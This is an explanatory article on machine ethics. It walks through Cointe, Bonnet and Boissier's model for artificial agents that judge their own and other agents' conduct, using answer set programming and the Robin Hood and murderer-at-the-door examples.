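# How artificial agents judge one another's morality with explicit knowledge of the good and the right

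## What it means for one artificial agent to judge another

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways towards people and other machines. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers. Most researchers in machine ethics have asked how a single machine should choose its own acts, but a smaller group has asked how one artificial agent could judge the acts of another. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) proposed a model in which a software agent holds written moral knowledge and applies it both to its own options and to the conduct of the agents around it.

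### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A machine can behave well without any moral knowledge. The philosopher James Moor distinguished such machines from those with explicit moral knowledge in 2006, and again in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). He calls the first kind implicit ethical agents, whose ethics is in their design. For example, a cash machine checks the customer's funds and pays out the right amount, and a warning device in an aircraft alerts the pilot when the ground is near, but neither contains any statement about honesty or the value of life. An explicit ethical agent has such statements, in the form of general principles or rules of conduct. It applies them to the situation at hand and works out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor also describes a weaker category, ethical impact agents, whose acts merely have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch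 that gets its owner to appointments on time. The strongest category is full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will as adult humans do.

Explicit moral knowledge lets a machine justify an act by citing a principle and guides it in situations its designer did not foresee, two advantages that people in the field often mention. It also helps the machine judge others, because a written rule that cheating customers is immoral can be applied to any agent's conduct. A cash machine's withdrawal limit, by contrast, is part of how that machine works, and the machine cannot use it to judge another machine.

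Moor thought researchers could aim to build explicit ethical agents without first settling whether a machine can be conscious, since a chess program plays well without consciousness. The analogy is open to doubt because the rules of chess define winning, and nothing comparable defines a good moral decision. Moor recognized part of this difficulty. Because people disagree so often about ethics, he preferred to assess such a machine by the justifications it can give. Bonnet (2023), in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, holds that ethical programming does not make an agent ethical. In his view, the agent produces decisions that a human observer can judge to be ethical, and so it simulates ethics much as other programs simulate emotions. Either way, a "verdict" in this literature is the result of a computation over stored moral statements.

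### Beliefs, desires and other agents

Cointe and colleagues build their model within the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a standard way of programming agents. It goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as weighing conflicting considerations in light of what an agent believes, desires and values. In a program, according to *BDI Agent Architectures* (2020) by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, beliefs are the agent's information about its environment, other agents and itself. Desires are states of affairs for it to achieve, and intentions are its commitments to achieving particular ones.

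Suppose a delivery cart in a warehouse has two desires, to bring a parcel to bay 4 and to keep its battery above 20 per cent. A sensor reading gives it the belief that the battery is at 15 per cent. The program searches its library of plans, finds one that fits (drive to the charger and wait) and adopts it as an intention. The cart carries out the next step of the plan, updates its beliefs from its sensors and repeats the cycle.

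When a second cart works in the same warehouse and shares a single charger with the first, the two carts form a multi-agent system. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) defines this as a set of agents that interact in a shared environment and may build or join an organisation. The carts may interact directly, by sending messages, or indirectly, as when the first cart arrives and finds the charger occupied. If the second cart stays on the charger with a full battery, the first cart can register the act but cannot directly read the second cart's beliefs. The second cart may be hogging the charger, or it may have a broken gauge and believe its battery is empty.

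### Answer set programming

The demonstration that Cointe and colleagues built uses answer set programming, which Lifschitz (2008), in *What Is Answer Set Programming?*, describes as a form of declarative programming for difficult search problems. "Declarative" means that the programmer writes down rules about what holds and leaves the search to a solver. The solver returns answer sets, which are sets of conclusions consistent with the rules. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, illustrate the method with birds, which normally fly, and penguins, which do not. With some of the names changed, their program has two lines:

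```
can_fly(B) :- bird(B), not abnormal(B).
abnormal(B) :- penguin(B).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The two lines therefore mean that a bird can fly unless the solver can derive that it is abnormal, and that penguins are abnormal. Given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, the solver concludes that Tweety can fly. If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the solver no longer reaches that conclusion. The word `not` here expresses negation as failure, which means that a statement counts as false when the solver cannot derive it. In classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so it is awkward to use for moral rules, which are full of "normally" and "unless". If we replace birds with acts, flying with being permitted, and penguins with thefts, the same two lines permit every act that the solver cannot show to be a theft.

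Programmers also use a stricter form, called strong negation and written with a minus sign. The statement `-p` holds only if some fact or rule establishes that p is false. In a program that judges conduct, the choice between the two negations decides where the burden of proof lies. A rule presumes innocence if it clears an agent whenever the solver fails to derive its guilt, and presumes guilt if it clears the agent only when the solver derives its innocence. Cointe and colleagues use both negations in their demonstration, whose characters come from the Robin Hood legend. One agent can give to another as long as the solver cannot derive that the giver is poor, whereas the statement that stealing is not generous uses strong negation.

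Rules can also leave a matter open. If an agent speaks whenever the solver cannot derive that it stays silent, and stays silent whenever the solver cannot derive that it speaks, the solver returns two answer sets, one for each possibility.

### The good and the right

Cointe and colleagues divide moral knowledge into knowledge of the good and knowledge of the right. They illustrate the difference with a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad by ordinary moral rules, but some philosophers hold that the orphan may take the apple. A person can agree with them and still accept the rule against stealing, because an act can be bad by that rule and still be right in the circumstances.

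A theory of the good, in this usage, consists of moral values and moral rules, and it settles which acts are moral or immoral in which situations. A theory of the right consists of ethical principles together with an order of preference among them. It settles which act to choose, given what is possible, what the agent desires and what is moral. An agent's stored version of the first is its goodness knowledge, and its stored version of the second is its rightness knowledge. (Philosophers draw the line between the good and the right in more than one way, and not all of them would put a rule against stealing on the side of the good.)

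The main normative theories differ over what makes an act right, or over what matters most in assessing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) uses the example of someone who plainly needs help. Consequentialists assess choices solely by the states of affairs they bring about, so a utilitarian, who is one kind of consequentialist, helps because helping maximises well-being. Consequentialists must first specify which states of affairs are valuable, and can then call right whatever brings about more of them. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the good is "prior to the Right". Deontologists put duties and rules at the centre, and help because a moral rule requires it. Virtue ethicists put character at the centre, and help because that is what a charitable or benevolent person does.

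The doctrine of double effect, which Cointe and colleagues credit to Thomas Aquinas, is a narrower principle for acts that have both a good and a bad effect. It permits such an act if the act itself is good or indifferent, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, later versions all stress the difference between causing grave harm as a side effect and causing it as a means.

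People who agree that stealing is bad can still disagree about whether a hungry orphan may steal an apple. A consequentialist may call the theft right because the child's hunger matters more than the price of the apple. A deontologist whose rule against stealing admits no exceptions will call it wrong. The doctrine of double effect, read strictly, also forbids it, because the theft is the means of feeding the child. A single principle may also fail to decide between two options. Cointe and colleagues call this a dilemma, and it is why they let an agent hold several ranked principles.

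### Why an agent would need to judge another

Cointe and colleagues define judgment as the faculty of picking out the most satisfying option by a set of ethical principles, "for ourselves or someone else". Judging others has practical uses for an agent. It may have to choose a partner for a joint task, or delegate a task and depend on the result. A group may want to sanction a member that behaves badly. An agent that trains others has to tell good conduct from bad to know what to reward. Of these uses, Cointe and colleagues mention collaboration and punishment, and they name transport and high-frequency trading as settings in which many agents act at once.

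Agents most need to judge one another in what Boissier and colleagues call societies, which are open organisations that agents of different designs can join or leave at any time. Nobody can inspect every member in advance, and a newcomer may follow a moral code that the others do not share.

Where all agents in a system accept the same rules, it may well be enough to publish the rules, detect breaches and penalise them. Bonnet (2016), in *Architectures for Ethical Autonomous Agents*, asks what to do when laws alone cannot define good behaviour, when good behaviour rests on subjective values, or when the system ought to respect several points of view. Shared rules are also hard to establish, and Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, notes the difficulty of getting many autonomous agents to agree on even a single norm.

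### What the designs before 2016 left out

Cointe and colleagues sort earlier ethical agents into four families. The first is ethics by design, in which the designer analyses in advance the situations an agent may meet and programs a response to each. The standard example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots. In the procedure that Bonnet reproduces, the robot may fire only if it has authorisation, has distinguished its target, would break no law of war and is obliged to fire under its rules of engagement. Ethics by design can be a direct and safe way to implement rules. But the checks are the robot's own operating procedure and contain no general moral concept that it could apply to another machine. Nor can anyone measure how far the ethics of two such robots differ.

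The second family learns from cases that experts have judged. Nallur describes a medical adviser that derived general rules from training cases. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, the program advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, and explains why. The nurse may ignore the advice, and the developers never tested the system with human users. Cointe and colleagues object that experts still have to describe many situations, that the learning can go wrong, and that the agent reasons by similarity to past cases instead of by deduction. They also object that the agent's knowledge is not explicit, which is a little harsh because Bonnet, in the same year, said the approach explicitly represents some ethical principles.

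A third group of researchers wrote philosophical principles directly as logic programs. By 2007 they had written versions of Aristotelian ethics, Kant's categorical imperative and the doctrine of double effect. These programs made theories of the right precise, but they commonly left the theory of the good as a parameter for someone else to fill in, and each judged an option by only one principle. Later work has relaxed the one-principle limit. HERA, a 2017 project, models several ethical principles as logical formulae, although people still have to supply the causal models that link actions to consequences.

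Cognitive architectures, the fourth family, came closest. They represent beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, sometimes with heuristics or a model of emotion, and their agents can use norms and justify their decisions. But according to Cointe and colleagues, none of them implemented explicit reasoning about the ethics of other agents. The earlier designs often treated other agents as part of the environment.

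This survey comes from people offering a rival model, so it calls for some caution. Nallur's independent survey, four years later, is consistent with it, since the governors, constraint checkers and learning agents he describes mostly regulate the acts of the agent that contains them. A 2018 robot ran simulations to see whether its own acts, or those of others around it, would harm anyone, but it used the results to change its own plans. At least one earlier model does address judging others. Wenji Mao and Jonathan Gratch published a model of responsibility judgment in multi-agent interactions in 2013, which Cointe and colleagues cite only in passing. That model assigns credit or blame for an outcome, but it does not give the judge separate theories of the good and the right.

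Four questions apply to any framework that tries to fill this gap. First, does the judging agent know only the other agent's act, or also the beliefs, desires and moral code behind it? Second, does the judge's moral knowledge come from a programmer's rules, a set of examples or a text in ordinary language? Third, is the verdict a yes or no on one act, a score over many, or something else? Fourth, what is the verdict used for? The use matters because a mistake in choosing a partner may lose one agent a trade, while a mistake in training can shape everything another agent learns to do.

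## The ethical judgment process: from beliefs to a rightful act

Cointe and colleagues begin with an agent judging its own options, which is the simplest case because the agent has access to all of its own beliefs, desires and moral knowledge. Their ethical judgment process starts from the state of the world. The agent works out what it believes and wants, which acts it would like to do, which it is able to do, which are moral, and which its ethical principles favour. The result is a set of rightful acts.

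They write the process as a tuple, which is an ordered list:

$$EJP = \langle AP, EP, GP, RP, O \rangle$$

$AP$, $EP$, $GP$ and $RP$ are the awareness, evaluation, goodness and rightness processes. $O$ is a vocabulary, or "ontology", that all agents in the system share. It contains moral values ($O_v$), such as generosity and honesty, and moral valuations ($O_m$), such as moral, amoral and immoral, or degrees on a scale. Agents may still disagree about which acts are generous. Cointe and colleagues specify each function's inputs and outputs but let programmers decide how to compute it.

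### Awareness and evaluation

The awareness process consists of the agent's beliefs $B$, its desires $D$ and a situation assessment function $SA$:

$$AP = \langle B, D, SA \rangle, \qquad SA: W \to 2^{B \cup D}$$

$W$ is the current state of the world. $2^X$ is the set of all subsets of $X$, so $SA$ takes a state of the world and returns a set of beliefs and desires.

The evaluation process then sorts the agent's acts:

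$$EP = \langle A, A_d, A_c, DE, CE \rangle$$

$$DE: 2^D \times 2^A \to 2^{A_d}, \qquad CE: 2^B \times 2^A \to 2^{A_c}$$

$A$ is the set of acts the agent knows about, each with its conditions and consequences. The desirability evaluation $DE$ compares these acts with the agent's desires and returns the desirable ones, $A_d$. The capability evaluation $CE$ compares the acts in $A$ with the agent's beliefs and returns the feasible ones, $A_c$ (Cointe and colleagues sometimes write $A_p$ for the same set).

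In the Robin Hood program, the characters can give, court, tax, steal or wait. A character can give only if he or she is not poor, and giving makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. Robin desires two kinds of act for their own sake, courting Marian and stealing from anyone rich. Other characters desire states of affairs. Prince John, for example, desires to be rich. The program counts an act as desirable if the agent wants either the act or one of its consequences, so Prince John finds it desirable for anyone to give to him.

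The program has no situation assessment function. Cointe and colleagues typed in Robin's beliefs by hand, so the demonstration begins after the awareness stage.

### Goodness

The goodness process identifies the moral acts, $A_m$, using the agent's value supports $VS$, its moral rules $MR$ and a moral evaluation function $ME$:

$$GP = \langle VS, MR, A_m, ME \rangle$$

$$ME: 2^D \times 2^B \times 2^A \times 2^{VS} \times 2^{MR} \to 2^{A_m}$$

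A value support has the form $\langle\langle a, w\rangle, v\rangle$, where $a$ is an act, $w$ a situation and $v$ the value that the act promotes in that situation. For generosity, Cointe and colleagues give this example:

$$\langle\langle give(\alpha), \{belief(poor(\alpha))\}\rangle, generosity\rangle$$

The symbol $\alpha$ stands for any agent. The whole expression means that giving to an agent promotes generosity if the giver believes that agent to be poor. It does not yet make generosity a good thing. That is the job of a moral rule, which has the form $\langle w, \langle a, v\rangle, m\rangle$ and attaches a valuation $m$ to an act or a value in a situation. "Killing a human is immoral" becomes:

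$$\langle\{human(\alpha)\}, \langle kill(\alpha), \_\rangle, immoral\rangle$$

The blank takes the place of a value because this rule applies directly to an act. Other rules name a value and leave the act blank. For instance, Bonnet writes "being generous is moral" as $\langle\_, \langle\_, generosity\rangle, moral\rangle$, where the first blank means that the rule applies in any situation. An agent that holds this rule, has the value support for generosity and believes that Paul is poor can infer that giving to Paul promotes generosity and is therefore moral.

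The division of labour between the two kinds of statement is flexible. In the Robin Hood program any gift to another agent is generous, and the condition about poverty sits in the moral rule:

```
moral(robin_hood,A,X,B) :- generous(A,X,B), poor(B), action(X).
```

By this rule, Robin regards an act X by A towards B as moral if X is generous and B is poor. A gift to Prince John is generous but does not count as moral, whereas under the formal value support above it would not be generous at all. Under both formulations, only gifts to the poor are moral.

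Small differences in wording can change which acts count as honest. Cointe and colleagues describe one form of honesty as avoiding statements that conflict with one's own beliefs. Their formal version is $\langle\langle tell(\alpha, \varphi), \{belief(\varphi)\}\rangle, honesty\rangle$, which means that telling someone $\varphi$ promotes honesty if the speaker believes $\varphi$. A silent agent also avoids statements that conflict with its beliefs, but its silence does not promote honesty under this tuple.

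An act can belong to $A_m$ even if the agent does not want to do it and is unable to. *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), a longer French account of the model, gives the example of saving the world. A set of moral acts alone does not distinguish immoral acts from acts the rules do not cover. The Robin Hood program uses strong negation to record immoral acts separately. From Robin's rules, it derives that giving to Paul is moral and taxing him is immoral.

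### Rightness

An agent that knows which acts are desirable, feasible and moral may still not know what to do, since the three sets need not overlap. The rightness process settles the matter:

$$RP = \langle P, \succ_e, A_r, EE, J \rangle$$

$P$ is the agent's set of ethical principles, $\succ_e$ is its order of preference among them, and $A_r$ is the set of rightful acts. Each principle $p$ is a function that answers yes ($\top$) or no ($\bot$) to whether an act is right:

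$$p: 2^A \times 2^B \times 2^D \times 2^{MR} \times 2^V \to \{\top, \bot\}$$

Its inputs are acts, beliefs, desires, moral rules and values. The remaining two functions apply the principles and then the ranking:

$$EE: 2^{A_d} \times 2^{A_p} \times 2^{A_m} \times 2^P \to 2^E, \quad E = A \times P \times \{\bot, \top\}$$

$$J: 2^E \times 2^{\succ_e} \to 2^{A_r}$$

The ethics evaluation $EE$ checks each act against each principle and records each result as a triple of act, principle and result. These triples can be laid out as a table with one row per act and one column per principle. The judgment function $J$ uses this table and the ranking to return the rightful acts.

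### The murderer at the door

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the rightness process with a case that the writer Benjamin Constant raised against Kant's view that lying is always wrong. Agent A hides in B's house to escape C, who wants to kill him. C comes to the door, asks where A is and threatens to kill B if B does not cooperate. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and one desire, to avoid trouble with C. B knows where A is and can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

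B holds three principles. P1 approves any possible act that at least one moral rule or desire motivates. P2 rejects any act that a moral rule forbids. P3 is the doctrine of double effect. Cointe and colleagues publish these answers:

| Act | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
| Lie | yes | no | no |
| Refuse to answer | yes | yes | yes |

The first two columns follow from B's rules and desire. Telling the truth respects the rule against lying and keeps B out of trouble, which is enough for P1. It fails P2 because it helps a murderer. A lie protects A but breaks the rule against lying. Refusing to answer breaks neither rule.

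B ranks P3 above P2 and P2 above P1, and applies the ranking lexicographically, which means it compares the acts on the top principle and turns to the next one only to separate acts that are still tied. P3 eliminates the lie and leaves truth-telling and refusal tied. P2 then eliminates truth-telling, so B refuses to answer without using P1. Cointe and colleagues point out that without this tie-breaking rule, B would face a dilemma between telling the truth and refusing.

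Cointe and colleagues assert the answers under P3 without working through the doctrine's four conditions. The verdict on lying is easy to reconstruct, since the act itself is bad by B's rules. The verdict on telling the truth is much harder to reconstruct. Telling the truth has a good effect, B's safety, and a bad effect, A's death. It is unclear whether that death is a side effect of B's answer or the means by which B satisfies C and escapes, and whether B's safety is a grave enough reason to permit it. Bonnet's wording of this last condition requires the good effect to be at least equivalent to the bad one. B's life might balance A's, but the desire that Cointe and colleagues give B is only to avoid trouble.

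To compute the P3 column, a program would need to know which effects cause which, what B intends and how serious each effect is. The example supplies none of this. Earlier logic programs did spell the doctrine out, but in the murderer example it is a column of answers that someone has filled in. (How well any of these programs capture the theories they name is a larger question.)

The ranking also has almost no effect in this example. Refusing to answer has a yes in every column, so it wins under all six possible orders of the three principles. Changing the doubtful yes for truth-telling to a no would remove the tie but leave B's choice the same.

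### Robin Hood's choice

The Robin Hood program is a better test of the ranking, because none of Robin's options satisfies every principle. Paul is the only poor character, Marian is unmarried and Robin himself is not poor. In this situation Robin has eleven possible acts. He also has six principles, which Cointe and colleagues call naive, meant to illustrate different priorities between morality and desire. The 2016 paper gives code for only the first, but Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, describe the others in words. In Robin's order of preference, they are:

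1. perfAct, the "perfect" act, which is possible, desirable and moral, with nothing undesirable or immoral about it.
2. dutNR, a "duty" principle, which approves possible and moral acts that the agent does not desire and that have no immoral consequences.
3. desNR, a "desire" principle, which approves possible and desirable acts with no immoral consequences.
4. dutFst, which approves possible and moral acts with no immoral consequences, whether or not the agent desires them.
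5. nR, which approves possible acts that are not undesirable and have no immoral consequences.
6. desFst, which approves possible acts that are not undesirable.

The program's answers are as follows, with acts that get identical answers sharing a row.

| Possible acts | perfAct | dutNR | desNR | dutFst | nR | desFst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
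| Steal from Prince John; steal from Peter; court Marian | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Give to Little John, Marian, Prince John or Peter; steal from Little John or Marian; wait | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

(The wording of desFst does not quite fit its column. Any act that passes nR should also pass desFst as described, yet eight acts pass the one and fail the other. The column makes sense if desFst requires that the agent actually desire the act.)

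None of the eleven acts is perfect, because Robin does not desire the only one that is moral by his rules. The program therefore moves down to dutNR. Only giving to Paul satisfies it, so Robin gives to Paul.

Every act passes in the nR column, so every theft on the list counts as free of immoral consequences, even theft from Robin's friends Marian and Little John. The program includes the statement that stealing is not generous, but Robin's printed moral rule concerns only the poor, and none of these four victims is poor. Robin therefore judges stealing from them to be neither moral nor immoral, and only his desires distinguish one theft from another.

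The rule that picks the rightful act is short. With simpler names, and without the details of who acts on whom, it reads:

```
outranked(P,X) :- approves(P,X), above(Q,P), approves(Q,Y).
rightful(X) :- approves(P,X), not outranked(P,X).
```

The solver ignores principle P's approval of act X if some higher principle Q approves any act Y. In effect, it goes down the ranking to the first principle that approves something and returns every act that principle approves. This is simpler than the lexicographic method in the murderer case because the solver never uses a lower principle to break a tie. Given B's table and ranking, the same code would return both telling the truth and refusing to answer.

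Now suppose that Robin swaps two neighbouring principles, so that the desire principle desNR ranks above the duty principle dutNR, while his beliefs, desires and moral rules stay the same. No act satisfies perfAct, as before, and the next principle is now desNR. Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian all satisfy it, so they become rightful, and giving to Paul no longer is. The lexicographic method would not narrow the choice further, because the three acts have the same answer in every column.

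The six principles can be ranked in 720 orders. All eleven acts fail perfAct and satisfy nR, so neither principle can separate one act from another, and the outcome depends on which of the other four ranks highest. Two of these (dutNR and dutFst) favour giving to Paul, and two (desNR and desFst) favour the thefts and the courtship. With lexicographic comparison, giving to Paul is rightful in 360 of the orders and the other three acts are rightful in the remaining 360. In the 144 orders that rank nR above all four of these principles, however, the published code classes all eleven acts as rightful.

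So whoever writes the ranking makes most of the moral decisions in this example, and the model provides no basis for preferring one ranking to another. But because the ranking is explicit, someone who objects to Robin's thefts can find the line that leads to them and change it, which is difficult in a system whose priorities are scattered through its code.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses a ranking differently, in an example where an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Each of the aircraft's principles names something it would be unethical to cause or allow, and the principles are ranked by how grave a violation would be. The aircraft favours the plan that violates the fewest principles and the least grave ones. Robin's program instead checks whether an act satisfies the highest-ranked principle available, and never adds up the act's violations.

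### What the 2016 model leaves out

Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is qualitative. A moral rule can call something "quite good", but the model has no degrees of desire, capability or rightness. For example, Robin cannot want to court Marian more than he wants to rob Peter, and the model treats an act that will probably fail as just as feasible as one that is certain to succeed. When the desire principle approves three acts, Robin cannot judge one to be much better than the others.

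The model also judges acts one at a time, a restriction that Cointe and colleagues adopt for simplicity. This is awkward for Robin Hood, who is famous for stealing from the rich to give to the poor. His program judges the theft and the gift separately, so it cannot count the gift in favor of the theft that makes it possible.

The program's model of giving shows why sequences of actions matter. A gift makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. If the program updated Robin's beliefs after his gift to Paul and ran again, Robin would be too poor to give anything more, and he would desire to rob Paul, who would now be rich.

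Finally, Cointe and colleagues say that the ethical principles need more precise definitions before they can capture the range of theories that philosophers have proposed. They planned to encode real codes of conduct from medicine and finance to test how general the model is. They also wanted to measure how far a behaviour falls short of being right or good, so that an agent could determine how similar two ethics are.

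### The version for BDI agents

A BDI agent acts on intentions, so it must still choose among its rightful acts. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier placed the judgment process inside the BDI cycle. The agent updates its beliefs and desires from its perceptions and other agents' messages. The judgment process uses these to determine the rightful acts, and the agent's ordinary deliberation function then chooses among them and forms an intention. If Robin had three rightful acts, his deliberation function would have to select one on grounds other than rightfulness.

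Cointe and colleagues (2017) call this use "judgment for decision" and distinguish it from the judgment of others. They recommend designing the agent so that it can choose only acts it has judged ethical. Such an agent always behaves ethically by its own standards at the time. They add that the agent may judge the same act differently once its knowledge changes.

They also specify that an act is right only in relation to the other acts available. If the starving orphan could get the apple honestly, stealing it would no longer be right. Robin's table works the same way. If we remove Paul from the story but keep the original ranking, no act satisfies the duty principle. The solver then moves on to the desire principle, and robbing Prince John becomes rightful because there is no longer anyone poor to help.

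The 2017 article labels each set of beliefs, desires, rules or principles with the agent it belongs to. It groups beliefs and desires as the agent's contextual knowledge, separate from its goodness knowledge and its rightness knowledge. An agent can then replace its own sets with another agent's, which it needs to do when it judges others. The 2017 article also requires a total order of principles, whereas the 2016 model allowed a partial order, in which an agent might have no preference between two principles.

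In the new version, an act can also be both desirable and undesirable, if the agent wants the act but dislikes its consequences. An act can also be desirable because it makes possible another act that the agent wants. The agent in the model can therefore look ahead a little when judging what is desirable, but still not when judging what is moral. An act is now "amoral" if the agent is morally indifferent to it, as opposed to having no moral knowledge about it.

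Value supports developed too. In the asset management paper an act can go against a value, and one value can be part of a broader one, as environmental reporting is part of concern for the environment. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, define generosity by its results:

$$\langle any, poor(a), \neg poor(a), generosity, promote\rangle$$

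Here any act that takes an agent $a$ from being poor to not being poor promotes generosity, so the programmer no longer has to list every kind of generous act. However, this definition excludes a small gift that leaves its recipient poor and includes a robbery that lifts a poor accomplice out of poverty.

The murderer at the door appears again in the 2017 article, this time without the doctrine of double effect. Under B's moral rules, endangering others and lying are now both immoral, and B knows that refusing to answer means dying in A's place. Only two principles remain. An act satisfies P1 if it is possible and motivated by a moral rule or a desire, and it satisfies P2 if it is possible and breaks no moral rule. All three acts satisfy P1, but only refusing satisfies P2, because telling the truth endangers A and lying is itself immoral. B ranks P1 first, which leaves the three acts tied,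 so B uses P2 to break the tie and refuses to answer.

This time a reader can derive every entry in the table from the stated rules. The drawback is that B goes to his death without the principles ever weighing his life against anything, because his rule is about endangering others and his wish to avoid trouble counts only under P1. The text still describes the dilemma that would arise without tie-breaking as one between truth and refusal, although P1 now approves the lie as well. The published code still allows every act that the top principle approves, so it does not implement the lexicographic choice that the text describes.

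Cointe and colleagues implemented this version on JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems, and tested it with agents that trade shares on a simulated market. It still lacked the degrees of rightness they had wanted in 2016, and they had not tried it with uncertain consequences. They suggested adding a way to reason about causes, which a program would need to work out the verdicts of double effect for itself.

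## Judging another agent with none, some or all of its knowledge

An agent that can run the ethical judgment process on its own options can use much the same process to judge another agent. It observes an act, runs the process with its own knowledge or the other agent's, and checks whether the act is in the resulting set of moral acts, $A_m$, or in the set of rightful acts, $A_r$. The two checks are separate, so an act can pass one and fail the other. Cointe and colleagues liken the procedure to the human theory of mind, by which people put themselves in someone else's place.

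### What the judge substitutes

How far an agent can put itself in another's place depends on what it knows about the other. In a blind judgment, the judging agent knows only what the judged agent did, perhaps because the two cannot communicate or do not want to. It judges that behavior using its own beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles. In a partially informed judgment, it replaces some of these with the judged agent's, and in a fully informed judgment it replaces them all.

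| Kind of judgment | What the judge takes from the judged agent | Question the verdict answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Only the act | Would this act be moral or right for me, as I see things? |
| Situation-aware | Beliefs, desires and known acts | Given what the agent believed and wanted, was the act moral or right by my standards? |
| Theory-of-good-aware | Value supports, moral rules and known acts | Was the act moral by the agent's own rules? |
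| Theory-of-right-aware | Ethical principles and their ranking | Does the agent's way of reconciling morality and desire lead to the same acts as mine? |
| Fully informed | All of the above | Did the agent act as its own ethics required? |

A judge that borrows another agent's moral rules must also borrow its list of acts, because a rule can name an act that the judge does not know. This kind of judgment suits agents whose roles give them special duties. Cointe and colleagues compare it to judging a physician by the code of medical ethics, which does not bind the person judging.

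An agent can predict how another agent will judge it by using that agent's theory of the right. Suppose Little John ranks the desire principle above the duty principle. Under this ranking, Robin's thefts are rightful but his gift to Paul is not. Robin can apply the ranking to his own options and expect Little John to disapprove of the gift, even if they agree on every moral rule.

The five names cover eight different tests. The situation, the theory of the good and the theory of the right can each come from either agent, which gives eight combinations. A judge that borrows the theory of the good may use either agent's view of the situation. One that borrows the theory of the right may also use either agent's theory of the good, except that borrowing everything makes the judgment fully informed. "Theory-of-right-aware" therefore covers three tests that can disagree with one another, and a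 reported verdict means little without a list of what the judge substituted. Cointe and colleagues hold that every verdict is relative to the knowledge behind it. (This describes the computation, and a designer can accept it without being a moral relativist.)

### Robin Hood judges Little John

In the Robin Hood program, Little John gives to Peter. The program records this as a new belief of Robin's, `done(little_john,give,peter)`, and two rules produce the verdict. With simpler names, they are:

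```
verdict(A,ethical,B)   :- rightful(A,X,C), done(B,X,C), A != B.
verdict(A,unethical,B) :- agent(A), done(B,_,_), A != B,
                          not verdict(A,ethical,B).
```

$A$ is the judge, $B$ is the judged agent, $X$ is an act and $C$ is the agent it affects. By the first rule, $B$ is ethical if $B$ has done something that would be rightful for $A$. By the second, $B$ is unethical if $B$ has done anything and the solver cannot derive that $B$ is ethical.

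Robin first judges Little John blind, using none of Little John's knowledge. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor agent. He evidently believes that Peter is rich, since he finds it desirable to rob him and desires to rob only the rich. His one rightful act is giving to Paul, which satisfies his duty principle. Little John gave to Peter instead, so the first rule does not match and the second returns "unethical". Robin has no rule against giving to Peter. But the `not` in the second rule is negation as failure, so the program judges an agent unethical whenever it cannot prove that the agent acted ethically.

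Cointe and colleagues then replace Robin's beliefs with Little John's, which are that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Robin's moral rule, that generous acts towards the poor are moral, now covers the gift to Peter instead of a gift to Paul. Robin still has no desire to give, so no act is perfect and the program again moves down to the duty principle, which this time allows only giving to Peter. Little John did give to Peter, so the verdict changes to "ethical". By the formal definition, a situation-aware judge would also take over Little John's desires and known acts, but changing the beliefs is enough here.

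The full judgment replaces all of Robin's beliefs, desires and knowledge bases with Little John's. Robin can then reproduce Little John's whole reasoning and compare the two judgments of the same act. The paper does not report a verdict for this case.

The two rules have some odd consequences. The verdict is about the agent, and a single match is enough for "ethical", so Little John would still come out ethical if he gave to Paul and then robbed Marian. The first rule also requires the match to be among the acts open to Robin. Robin cannot give to himself, so a gift from Little John to Robin could never count as ethical, however poor Robin was. If Little John were too poor to give anything, nothing he could do would match Robin's gift to Paul, and Robin would condemn him for not doing something he couldn't do. Some of this is easy to repair. *Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet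 and colleagues, 2018), a later report from the same project, attaches the verdict to each act and the time it happened.

### Mistaking a difference of belief for a fault

In the program, Robin and Little John disagree only about who is poor, and both gifts follow from Robin's rule of giving to the poor. Yet the blind verdict is "unethical", which is also what the program would call a robber. Boissier and colleagues sort an agent's observed acts into those that conform to the judge's ethics and those that do not, but they acknowledge that this does not show why an act failed to conform. The judge and the judged agent may differ in their theory of the right, their theory of the good or their assessment of the situation.

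A judge with more information can look for the cause of a disagreement by substituting the other agent's knowledge for its own, one kind at a time. If substituting Little John's beliefs alone changes the verdict from unethical to ethical, as it does here, the disagreement about facts is enough to explain the different verdicts. The method is less helpful when any of several substitutions would change the verdict, or when only two together would change it.

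A judge without that information can at least be slow to condemn. Boissier and colleagues point out that judging is itself an act, so an agent's ethics can apply to it. An agent could hold, for example, that it is bad to judge others on too few observations. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that build up images of one another's ethical behaviour, so one unlucky verdict need not be decisive. However, more observations do not help if the two agents keep disagreeing about who is poor, because the same error will recur with every gift.

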